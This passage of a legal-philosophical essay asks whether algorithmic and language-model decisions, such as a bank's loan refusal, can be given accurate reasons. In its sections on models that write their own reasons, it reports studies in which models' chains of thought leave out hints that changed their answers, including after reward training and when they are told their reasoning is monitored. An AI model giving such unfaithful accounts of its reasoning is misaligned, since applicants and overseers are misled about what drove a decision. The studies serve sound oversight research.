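Only 32 judges took part in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, so the figure of 45 per cent is imprecise, but a larger experiment found the same general pattern. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) tested 299 judges from seven countries and again could barely detect an effect of precedent, which they estimated to be smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant. Neither experiment shows that the judges were unaware of what moved them. Some may have known that they felt sorry for a defendant and left it out because the law gave it no weight, and a reader could not tell from the opinion whether they knew.

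*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, and found that precedent strongly affected its decisions. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, legally irrelevant factors swayed the judges more easily than the model. An opinion that cited the precedent would therefore have been a more accurate account of the model's decision than of a typical judge's. This doesn't make the model a better judge, since the 91 law students in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) also followed the law rather than their sympathies.

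### A double standard?

These findings suggest an objection to the sceptical argument. The law accepts officials' stated reasons even though they sometimes leave out what motivated the decision. It has never required an account of how an official's brain produced a decision, so requiring such an account of a neural network would be a double standard.

The objection counts against requiring an account of a model's circuits, but it can't excuse a decision letter that gives false reasons. The law tolerates reasons that nobody can verify, but not reasons that have been shown to be false. In the census case, the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Secretary's explanation because documents contradicted it, and it did so without any theory of how his brain worked.

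Defenders of the different treatment can also point out that people can answer questions about their reasons. A supervisor could ask the officer to show how he calculated the shopkeeper's repayment ratio, and would learn that he never had. A language model can answer questions too, but each answer is more generated text and may be just another plausible story. The observer test that Morris and colleagues used on people would help check this. If a model predicts how it would treat altered applications no better than a second model that has seen the same decisions, asking it about its reasons adds little. However, the bank can rerun a model on the same file with one fact changed. It can't do that with an officer, because he remembers the file and knows that someone is checking.

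Giving a reason also commits a person in later cases. An officer who says that he refuses anyone above a certain ratio will find it awkward to approve the next applicant above it. A language model normally has no record of the reasons it gave in other cases unless the bank supplies one, and an updated version may decide differently. But officers also forget and change jobs. Applicants mainly rely on the institution to stand by its reasons, and a bank that uses a model can do this by checking whether the model treats other applicants with the same ratio the same way. If the bank doesn't check, the model's stated reasons constrain later decisions less than an officer's would.

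Officials differ from models most clearly in responsibility, because an officer who lies about his reasons can lose his job and a model has nothing comparable to lose. This is a good argument for requiring a person or an institution to adopt the reasons and answer for them, as the *Chenery* rule does. It doesn't show that a responsible person's reasons are more accurate, since the judges in the experiments were used to signing their opinions. And a staff member who signs 300 letters a day without reading them is only formally responsible for the reasons they give.

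The law should arguably be stricter with networks than with officials. One bank officer's unconscious dislike of an accent affects only the files he handles, while the same flaw in the bank's network affects every applicant. Networks are also easier to test, because the bank can run them as often as it likes. The law is lenient towards officials partly because people can find out so little about their thinking, and that reason is weaker for networks.

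Caputo argues that networks could become easier to inspect than officials. He calls human minds "true black boxes" and says that AI systems are "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". A reviewer might look for a pattern of activations associated with pretext, or check whether a model really considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed. He accepts that current techniques give limited insight into large models.

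He overstates how often people rationalise their decisions post hoc. He calls this "the norm rather than the exception" and cites Nisbett and Wilson, whose experiments can't show how common it is. The evidence from Morris and colleagues suggests the opposite, at least for choices between options with visible attributes.

His claim about networks has some experimental support. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who planted hints in questions and tried to predict whether a language model would use them. Simple predictors that read the model's activations before it wrote any reasoning did as well as another language model that read all the reasoning. Predictors that read the activations after the reasoning was written did better. The activations therefore held information that a reader of the text would miss. But these predictors detect a kind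 of influence the researchers already knew to look for, and they don't explain how the model used the hint. Methods that turn activations into sentences are less restricted, but someone still has to confirm each sentence.

### Models that write their own reasons

The shopkeeper's bank could replace its scoring network with a language model that reads her file, decides and drafts the letter. Many such models write out their reasoning before they decide, which researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model decided, and a busy official might copy it straight into the letter.

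Caputo warns about what he calls hallucinated rationales. A model that denies a benefit claim might cite evidence that isn't in the file, or cite factors that are in the file but didn't determine the result. Staff can catch the first mistake by checking citations against the file, but they can't catch the second by reading the denial letter, because everything in it may be true except the claim that those factors determined the result. Caputo suggests testing such claims against the system's behaviour in similar cases. He also thinks people should compare a model's errors with officials' errors, which he suspects are more common than most people expect.

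Researchers test for the second mistake by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. They keep the cases where the model's answer changes to C and count how many of its explanations credit the remark:

acknowledgement rate = (switched answers whose text credits the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hint).

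If 40 of 100 answers switch and 10 of those 40 explanations cite the hint, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 30 explanations give some other reason for choosing C and omit the hint, even though it changed the answer.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. They also trained models in settings where using a hint earned a reward. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. A bank might get a similar result if it rewarded a model for writing letters that attract few complaints.

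Newer models vary widely in how often they credit hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 models with public weights on six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Rates also differed by kind of hint, at 53.9 per cent for hints about what the user believed and 35.5 per cent for hints that relied on consistency with other answers. Scoring accounts for some of the variation, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 explanations gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

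Young also searched for keywords referring to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. He interprets this as suppression, though a final answer is usually a short summary that omits most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer gets the less informative text. The bank would have to keep and read the reasoning to find out what the letter left out.

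### A cue in the file

In most of these tests, the hint is in the user's question, where it is hard to overlook. An official system would more often find a sensitive fact in a document it retrieved while working on a case. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this with 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

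In one scenario, a model answered a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers gave it information about the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call (a request that a model makes to another program, for example to fetch emails). The information was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the user's views. Among the answers that followed the user's preference, the researchers counted how many had a chain of thought that stated an intention to tailor the answer. This is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the user's politics, since a model can mention them without writing that it is acting on them.

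All 15 models stated the intention less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

The share of all answers that follow a cue without the model writing that it did so is

unreported share = share that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that state the intention).

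If half the answers follow the cue and 40 per cent of those state the intention, the unreported share is 30 per cent. Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the cue, depending on the condition. Some of these would have been the same without the cue, but the researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the model had taken no firm position without it. In every model, the unreported share was higher when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 percentage points.

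The shopkeeper's country of birth would probably reach the model through a retrieved document, and the model might have to infer it from her name and employment history. The tested models' reasoning was least informative under these two conditions. Neither Young nor Gema and colleagues tested the strongest closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which may do better or worse.

### When the reasoning matters to the answer

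A high acknowledgement rate would not show that models report their reasons accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model can acknowledge the hint while the rest of its stated reasoning has no effect on the answer, and that it can omit other important factors that researchers did not plant.

Researchers therefore also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) did this for 100 questions, with and without a cue. The cue changed the model's answer to 58 of them. With the cue present, the model still wrote out an argument, but far fewer of its steps affected the answer, even on questions where the model would have given the same answer without the cue. In the five cases where the model resisted the cue, about as many steps mattered as without the cue, though five cases are too few to prove anything.

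*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the model follows them to a wrong conclusion. It finds that whether the reasoning affects the answer depends on how difficult the task is. A model may need to write out a long calculation to get it right. It doesn't need to write out its reasoning to refuse someone over one missed payment, so any reasoning it does write could easily have no effect on the decision.

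Requirements to write reasons are also meant to affect the decision. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that people expect writing reasons to make judges deliberate more and follow the law more closely. If an official decides against a refusal because she can't justify it in writing, the reasons have helped to cause the decision. A chain of thought can have the same effect, but only if the model's answer depends on it.

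Another approach is to change the decision until it fits the explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a second model to check whether the explanation acknowledges the hint. If it doesn't, the hint is removed from the question and the first model answers again. Any final answer that depends on the hint therefore has an explanation that acknowledges it, so the acknowledgement rate is 100 per cent. The proof of this result assumes that the first model always gives the same answer to the same question and that the second model never makes a mistake. With this approach, the bank would decide again without any fact that its draft letter did not mention. That would work for a missed payment, which the bank can delete from the file, but much less well for a country of birth that the model can infer from many other details.

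### Which texts the law would accept

A text written by a model can justify a decision, report what caused it, or both. The legal duties in earlier sections treat justifications and causal reports differently.

| Duty | Sound justification that played no part in the decision | Accurate report of the cause, with no justification |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency's reasons | Unlawful if a challenger can prove it, which is rare | Not enough; the agency must connect the facts to its choice |
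| English duty to give reasons | Usually passes, unless it hides an unlawful purpose | Enough only if it deals with the main disputed issues |
| Australian statutes like the one in *Wingfoot* | Not enough | Enough if it is detailed enough to reveal a legal error |
| GDPR right to an explanation | Not enough | Enough, if the person can understand it |
| US credit notice | Not enough | Enough, if it gives the specific principal reasons |

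An accurate report may satisfy the duty to explain and still show that the decision was unlawful. If the bank truthfully writes that it refused the shopkeeper because she was born abroad, it has met that duty, but she also has a strong case to challenge the refusal.

For the last three duties, a chain of thought is not enough evidence that the letter is true, because models often leave out what changed their answers. The bank would have to rerun the case without the stated ground and check whether the refusal still stood, allowing for overlapping grounds. Invented rationales can pass review more easily under the first two duties, because courts mostly examine the text itself and language models are very good at producing text that reads like a careful decision. A claimant could challenge such a letter only with evidence of how the model behaves, and she would usually need the agency's permission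 or a court order to get it.

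## Can an explanation be accurate when behaviour does not decompose?

A bank can check a refusal letter by rerunning the case without the stated ground. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument implies that this check proves little. If considerations are separate only where the deciding system has separable parts, then a letter that cites the shopkeeper's repayment ratio draws a distinction that doesn't exist in a network without such parts. This is plausible for statements about what happens inside the network, but most statements in a refusal letter are about other things.

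### The smallest change that reverses a refusal

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people how their circumstances would have had to differ for them to get the outcome they wanted. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered the loan if that income had been £45,000. The Court of Justice later suggested something similar for CK.

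The usual definition picks the nearest successful case. Let M(x) be 1 if the model approves application x and 0 if it refuses, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between two applications. For a refused application x, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, define the counterfactual as

x* = the application x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) such that M(x′) = 1.

The definition depends only on the model's decisions, so it gives the same answer for the two networks that computed 3x₁ + x₂ in different ways. Anyone with access to the model can run it once on x* to confirm that it approves x*. Proving that no closer application would succeed requires a search, but a letter rarely needs that claim.

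Income is a separate consideration in this explanation because it has its own line on the application form. The network doesn't have to keep it separate afterwards, so premise 3 is false for statements of this kind.

They have other weaknesses. One is that many counterfactuals compete, and which is nearest depends on how the bank measures distance. Suppose the shopkeeper earns €2,000 a month and the repayments would be €1,000. She could get down to the limit of two-fifths by earning €2,500 or by borrowing less, so that she repays €800. A common measure divides each change by the typical variation in that figure among applicants:

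d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ.

If incomes typically vary by €1,000 and repayments by €100, the higher income is at a distance of 0.5 and the smaller loan at a distance of 2, so the higher income is nearer. If the bank compares percentages instead, she needs 25 per cent more income or 20 per cent lower repayments, so the smaller loan is nearer. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

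Some counterfactuals are also impossible in real life. Wachter and colleagues define them as changing some variables while holding the rest constant, but facts about people tend to change together. The shopkeeper might raise her income by opening a second shop, which would add to her debts, or by taking a job, which would leave her less time for the business. The bank's statement about €2,500 would still be true of its model, but she would have no way to make only that change. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating realistic combinations, such as a change of income together with a change of career. To do that, the bank needs to know how these facts are connected in the world, which it can't learn from its network's decisions alone.

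A third problem is that a counterfactual can stop working when the network is retrained. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained five small networks on home-equity credit data and computed counterfactuals for 250 people whom each network had classed as bad risks. They then made 200 altered versions of each network, for example by retraining it on a resampled dataset or changing its size. Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked in only 52 per cent of cases on average. The nearest successful application lies just past the boundary between refusal and approval, so a slight shift in the boundary can turn it into a refusal.

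Retraining doesn't make the bank's letter false, since the letter described the model used to refuse her, but it does make the letter bad advice if she spends a year following it. One method that Kostrzewa and Zięba tested, RobX, gave advice that nearly always remained valid after retraining, but the changes it recommended were more than twice as large. In tests on 39 datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that advice designed to remain valid after updates pushes people towards the profiles of the majority and can widen disparities between groups. They argue that lenders should share the burden by considering the old advice when they choose among equally accurate new models.

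### Facts that were enough

A counterfactual identifies what would have reversed a refusal. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. In symbols, a set S of inputs is sufficient for the decision on x if

M(x′) = M(x) for every application x′ that has the same values as x on the inputs in S.

The set is minimal if dropping any input would break the guarantee.

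Suppose the bank trains a network that exactly reproduces its old practice. It refuses anyone without a guarantor who has either a missed payment or a repayment ratio above two-fifths, and it approves everyone else. The shopkeeper's refusal then has two minimal sufficient reasons: no guarantor together with the missed payment, and no guarantor together with the high ratio. The nearest counterfactual might mention only the guarantor, because correcting the missed payment or the ratio alone would not have changed the decision. The sufficient reasons also include the missed payment and the high ratio.

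This guarantee is stricter than the sufficiency measure for credit notices, which resets the other factors to a single reference case. The guarantee requires the refusal to hold for every possible combination of the other factors. Twenty other yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, and 40 have about a trillion.

Because a scorecard's points add up, the bank can give each remaining factor its most favourable value separately and check whether the total still falls short. No equally quick check is known to work for every neural network. A modest network can represent any logical formula, so asking whether some combination of the free inputs leads to approval can amount to asking whether some assignment of true and false to its variables makes a formula true. Computer scientists know no method that always answers that question quickly, and most believe none exists.

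Finding a minimal set takes one such check per input. An algorithm starts with all the inputs, tries dropping each in turn, and leaves it out if the guarantee still holds. The result depends on the order in which the inputs are tried, and finding the smallest set of all is harder still. The lack of additivity therefore means that finding a sufficient reason takes more computing time, but once found, the reason is just as true of a network as of a scorecard. For a small credit model, software can often do the whole check. For a large one, the bank might have to settle for a set of facts that led to refusal in, say, 95 per cent of a sample of realistic applications.

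### Parity

One simple rule defeats both kinds of explanation. Let each of n inputs be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ is odd, and 0 if it is even.

Suppose the bank's form has 20 yes-or-no questions, and the bank refuses anyone who answers yes to an odd number of them. This function is called parity. The shopkeeper answers yes to seven.

Changing any one of her answers would get her the loan. No set of fewer than 20 answers guarantees the refusal, because changing any answer left out of the set would reverse the result. Allowing some exceptions doesn't help. Someone who knows 19 of her answers, and thinks the last is equally likely to be yes or no, still has only an even chance of predicting the decision. Shapley values don't help either. If the baseline is an applicant who answered no throughout, each of her seven yeses gets a seventh of the result, but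 each yes of an applicant with six gets zero, even though changing any one of them would turn that applicant's approval into a refusal.

Yet "the bank refuses when the number of yeses is odd" is a short, complete and accurate description of the rule. The shopkeeper learns almost nothing from it. A missed payment counts against half of all possible applicants and in favour of the other half, so she has no general claim about missed payments to dispute. If she corrects two answers, the corrections cancel out and the bank refuses her again. The bank could also truthfully give her an ordinary-looking reason, that it would have approved her without the missed payment, but it could write the same about any of the other 19 answers.

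No sensible lender would use this rule, and there is no reason to expect a network trained on credit records to learn it. But a programmer can build it from 19 identical gates in a row, each of which combines the result so far with the next answer. The resulting system is highly modular, yet the effect of each answer on the decision can't be separated from the effects of the others. Modularity is therefore not enough to provide useful reasons, and counterfactuals show that it isn't always necessary.

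Whether parity is meaningless also depends on the inputs. Suppose two credit bureaus each report whether the shopkeeper missed a payment in January and in February. The bank sends a file for manual review if the bureaus agree about one month and disagree about the other, since that suggests an error in one month's data. Those are exactly the files in which the four reports contain an odd number of yeses. The bank could truthfully tell her either that the bureaus disagreed about January but not February, or that her file contained three yeses. Both statements describe the same rule, but she can tell which record to check only from the first.

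### Accuracy at a coarser level

The statement about the bureaus could also be a claim about how a network works, namely that it first compares the bureaus for each month and then compares the two answers. Causal abstraction gives such a claim an exact meaning. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a small network, of which this is a simplified version. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two bureaus' reports for January, and x₃ and x₄ their reports for February:

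h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)

y = k₁ + k₂

The bank reviews the file if y is 1. The unit h₁ is active only if the first bureau alone reports a missed payment, and h₂ only if the second alone does. No single unit represents disagreement about January, but h₁ and h₂ together do, since the bureaus disagree exactly when the two units differ.

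The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, B₁ for disagreement about January and B₂ for disagreement about February, and it calls for a review if they differ. To test whether the network runs this algorithm, a researcher changes the network in the middle of a run, makes the matching change to the algorithm, and compares the results. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

translation(network after the change) = algorithm after the translated change

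for every change that the translation covers.

In one file, both bureaus report a missed payment in January, but only the first does in February. The hidden values h₁ to h₄ are 0, 0, 1 and 0, so y is 1 and the bank reviews the file. If we copy in h₁ and h₂ from a different file, in which only the second bureau reported a missed payment in January, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and y falls to 0. The algorithm predicts this, because B₁ and B₂ now both indicate disagreement. This is activation patching again, with an algorithm that predicts the result of each patch.

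The algorithm leaves out which bureau reported the missed payment, although the network's units encode it. The account is therefore incomplete, but everything in it is accurate, including its predictions of what would happen if someone interfered with the network. So an explanation of internal steps can also be true without matching the network unit by unit.

In a network trained on a similar task, Geiger and other colleagues found a match only after rotating a hidden layer. If researchers may rotate the layer, they could also try more complicated transformations, and each additional kind they allow makes a match easier to find.

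Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if there is no limit on how a network's activations are translated into an algorithm's steps, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, given a few technical conditions. The most important condition is that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart. Someone using a flexible enough translation can then recover the input from the activations, compute whatever intermediate step the algorithm requires, and attribute that step to the network.

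The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but in experiments flexible translations also worked on networks that couldn't. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on indirect object identification, the task from the circuit studies. With flexible translations, the result of every swap matched the proposed algorithm even when the models' weights were still random. Linear translations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. In another test, the flexible translations failed on names that were not in the data used to fit the translations, so they had learned something about particular names rather than a general procedure.

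A bank could exploit this freedom to claim that its network checks the repayment ratio before it considers payment history. It could keep making the translation more complicated until the claim passed the tests, but the claim about the order of the steps would then be empty. Any claim about which applicants the network refuses would still be as easy to test as before.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They keep a permissive definition of what it means to run an algorithm, but deny that every algorithm a network runs in this sense explains its behaviour. They argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. This sensible requirement would have excluded the translations that failed on new names. It doesn't guarantee a single explanation, because two algorithms might predict new cases equally well, just as rival circuits can pass the same tests.

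### What a simplified account may leave out

Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends simplified accounts of a network against some critics' objection that they must be untrue. It compares them with the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them but can still be used to explain how gases behave. The law goes wrong when the attraction matters, and someone relying on it might then conclude that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion when it would not have. The post's criterion is that an omission is harmful if it leads to the wrong conclusion about which intervention would have worked.

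This criterion suits refusal letters. Suppose the short decision tree that imitates the bank's network predicts that a guarantor would have changed the shopkeeper's result. If the network would in fact have approved her with one, the details the tree omits do her no harm on that point. If the network would still have refused her, the letter is wrong.

The comparison with physics makes the tree look better than it is in one respect. Scientists know roughly when the gas law fails, for example at high pressure, but the bank doesn't know when its tree fails. The bank could catch a wrong letter by rerunning the network itself, but that wouldn't show that the tree describes the bank's policy well in general.

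### Can anyone shorten a complex system?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a good general description of an advanced model is possible. They argue that if the one-paragraph explanation people want were enough to describe a model whose weights take up terabytes, the model could probably have been far simpler. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the many unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, which are often the risky ones.

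Almost every possible decision rule is too complicated to state in a 1,000-character letter. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible applicants, and 2^1,048,576 possible rules for deciding which of them to refuse. A letter of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, can take at most 2^8,000 forms, which is far too few to have a different letter for each rule.

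But a network's size is a poor guide to how long its explanation must be. An enormous network could compute parity, which takes one sentence to describe. Credit models can also be tiny compared with the models Hendrycks and Hiscott have in mind. The networks that Kostrzewa and Zięba trained on credit data have 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, for a total of 1,761 weights and constants, or about seven kilobytes. And training doesn't choose a rule at random from all the possible ones.

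Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build on this last point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that performs well on new cases must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that people can describe a regularity more briefly than by listing all its instances. They conclude that networks contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. An extracted explanation is faithful in their sense only if it predicts the right outputs and its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer.

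They admit that people may not be able to understand what researchers extract, since a network could depend on concepts that have no human equivalent. They call the hope that this is rare the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its weak form is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They offer the principle as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true, and ask others to prove or refute it. They also hold that each network has one true explanation of this kind, which is hard to reconcile with the many perfect but incompatible explanations that Méloux and colleagues found in very small networks.

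Both sides could be right about the same network. Regularities might reduce a table with a million rows to fifty pages of rules and exceptions, which an engineer could extract and use but the bank could not put in a letter. The compression argument is therefore strongest against duties to describe a system in general, such as the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the "principles" applied, and much weaker against duties to explain one refusal. The shopkeeper may be an unusual case that a summary omits, but the bank can still find out what would have changed the result for her.

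### One neuron and several reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to connect reasons with a network's internals without assuming that each reason has its own part. They treat a neuron as evidence about the input and allow it to support several propositions with different strengths.

The method takes a sample of situations and records the neuron's activation in each. It then multiplies the probability of each situation by e raised to the power of the activation. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition A is

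strength = ½ ln (odds of A after this weighting / odds of A before).

Consider a neuron in the bank's network and four equally likely kinds of applicant.

| Applicant | Activation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and high debts | 3 | 20.1 |
| Missed payment only | 2 | 7.4 |
| High debts only | 1 | 2.7 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

Weighting raises the odds that the applicant has a missed payment from 1 to about 7.4 (27.5 to 3.7), which gives a strength of 1. The odds of high debts rise to about 2.7, which gives a strength of ½. The neuron thus supports both propositions, but supports missed payments more strongly. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up their lists of activations, but the strength calculated from the combined list is generally not the sum of the individual neurons' strengths.

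They tested the method on small models. In one, a language model with half a billion parameters that classified film reviews, they found the five neurons that most strongly supported "positive" and the five that most strongly opposed it. When they pushed the supporting neurons in the opposite direction and set the others to their average values, about 98 per cent of correct "positive" answers changed to "negative".

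If the method works on credit models, it would be further evidence against premise 3, because it attributes separate considerations to a single part. But how strongly a neuron supports a proposition depends on which facts occur together in the sample. If applicants born abroad usually have short credit histories, a neuron that responds only to short histories will also support the proposition that the applicant was born abroad. Changing the neuron's activation would show that it affects the score, but not which of the two propositions matters. Also, the reasons the method identifies are reasons to believe something about an applicant, and that belief may not be a good reason to refuse her a loan.

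### Four ways to fail

People who call an explanation of a network inaccurate may have any of four faults in mind, and each calls for a different test.

| Fault | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| False | The bank blames the repayment ratio, but its network would refuse her at any ratio | Rerun the network with a lower ratio |
| Not unique | Two algorithms with different steps both fit the network | Have a second analyst repeat the work with another accepted method |
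| Too long | An exact account of the network's rules and exceptions fills fifty pages | Shorten it and see when its predictions start to fail |
| True but useless | The bank refuses when the number of yeses is odd | Ask what the applicant could dispute or change after reading it |

A lack of separable parts can make an explanation false if the explanation claims that such parts exist, but it doesn't by itself cause the other faults. Many of Méloux and colleagues' rival explanations assigned a distinct job to each part. Excessive length comes from irregular behaviour, which a perfectly modular rulebook can also have. A parity rule is useless to the applicant even when a chain of separate gates computes it.

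Premise 3 therefore fails for statements about how a decision depends on the facts in the application. It still applies to statements about facts the network has inferred, such as the shopkeeper's country of birth, because the form has no line for these facts that the bank could change.

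## What can a decision-maker do when no accurate short explanation exists?

The shopkeeper's bank can usually find something true to tell her about her refusal by rerunning its network. It may still be unable to write a letter that is short, true and useful, because the network's behaviour is too irregular to summarise or the network has inferred a fact that nobody can isolate. Rewording the letter would not solve either problem, but the bank can stop using the network, use a simpler or differently built model, let a rule or a person decide, or offer evidence about the system as a whole.

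### Decide without the network

Courts in France, Luxembourg and Texas have all objected to decisions by opaque systems, but none of them banned neural networks.

In 2018 French legislators allowed public bodies to base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. Opponents argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so an agency might not know which rules it had applied. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), France's constitutional court, upheld the law because it included safeguards. The agency must say that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. It may not let the algorithm process sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. It must also control the algorithm well enough to give the person a detailed, intelligible explanation of how the algorithm handled their case. The court concluded that an agency may not base a decision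 solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

If the bank freezes a network's weights after training, the network doesn't change while in use, and the bank can test each new version before installing it. The ban also doesn't apply if the algorithm is only one basis for the decision. But a bank that uses a frozen network can still fail its duty to explain. The court also assumed that the agency defines the rules and criteria in advance, and a bank that has measured its network's accuracy but can't state its criteria has only a weak argument that it has done so.

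French law is stricter about trade secrets than the GDPR, which lets a court or an authority decide how much the person may see. If a French agency can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone. According to an amendment proposed in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the details it must disclose include the parameters and any weighting applied to the person's case. The requirement covers weightings only where they exist, so it doesn't force every system to work like a scorecard.

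In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the European Court of Justice considered a directive on screening air passengers' records for links to terrorism or serious crime. The directive allows screening against "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this word rules out machine learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". It added that, because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

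The ban rests on an interpretation of one word in one directive, and it concerns systems that change themselves. The remark about opacity has wider implications because the right to an effective remedy comes from the EU Charter, and a network that no longer changes can be just as opaque. But the judges wrote only that opacity "might" have this effect, so a bank could answer with evidence that it can explain its results. They also accepted that passengers need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, as long as they understand enough to decide whether to sue. If passengers sue, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs work. The passengers must be able to do so too, unless state security is at risk.

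The Texas case was about the secrecy of a statistical model for rating teachers. Houston's school district used "value-added" scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results. A private company calculated the scores, and Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how. According to Ravitch (2017, *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*), the district dismissed 221 teachers in one year because of their scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), described a tension between the company's understandable secrecy and the teachers' constitutional right to due process.

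Courthouse News reported that the judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair. The ruling allowed the claim to go to trial but did not prohibit value-added scores. The parties settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would in practice stop the district from firing teachers based on these scores, because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

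If the bank gives up its network, the GDPR right to an explanation of an automated decision no longer applies, because the decision is no longer automated. The other duties remain, and the bank now relies on a loan officer to meet them. The main objection is that he may give inaccurate reasons, like the officer who stopped reading at the missed payment and then cited the repayment rule. If he also makes more mistakes than the network did, some applicants will be refused loans they should have received.

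### Choose a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also denied that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and debts, many different models often do about equally well, and she expected at least one of them to be simple.

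Her first argument works against general summaries, such as the decision tree that matched the bank's network in 95 of 100 cases, but not against a statement about one applicant, which the bank can check without reproducing the whole network. Her second argument depends on evidence about accuracy.

In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) review evidence that generalised additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the dataset is small. Tabular data is arranged like a spreadsheet, with a row for each applicant and a column for each fact. A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each fact, and can include terms for combinations of facts.

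Gradient-boosted decision trees generally do better than deep neural networks on the same kind of data. These models add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Seet and colleagues think networks lose their usual advantage because the columns of a table have no natural order, unlike the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence.

So a bank with a few dozen facts about each applicant may have little need for a neural network. But boosted trees, which outperform networks on such data, are also hard to read because each model contains so many trees. Software can quickly calculate exact Shapley values for boosted trees, while for deep networks it has to approximate them. Even exact values can fail to show which correction would help an applicant most. Additive models are the readable option, but a "competitive" model may still be less accurate,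 so the bank would have to measure the difference on its own records.

Even a readable model may not determine which reasons to give. The four-factor credit model from the discussion of adverse action notices fits on one line, but which notice was most faithful still depended on the measure used, because two of the factors interact. Models also become harder to read as interactions accumulate, and twenty facts can form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

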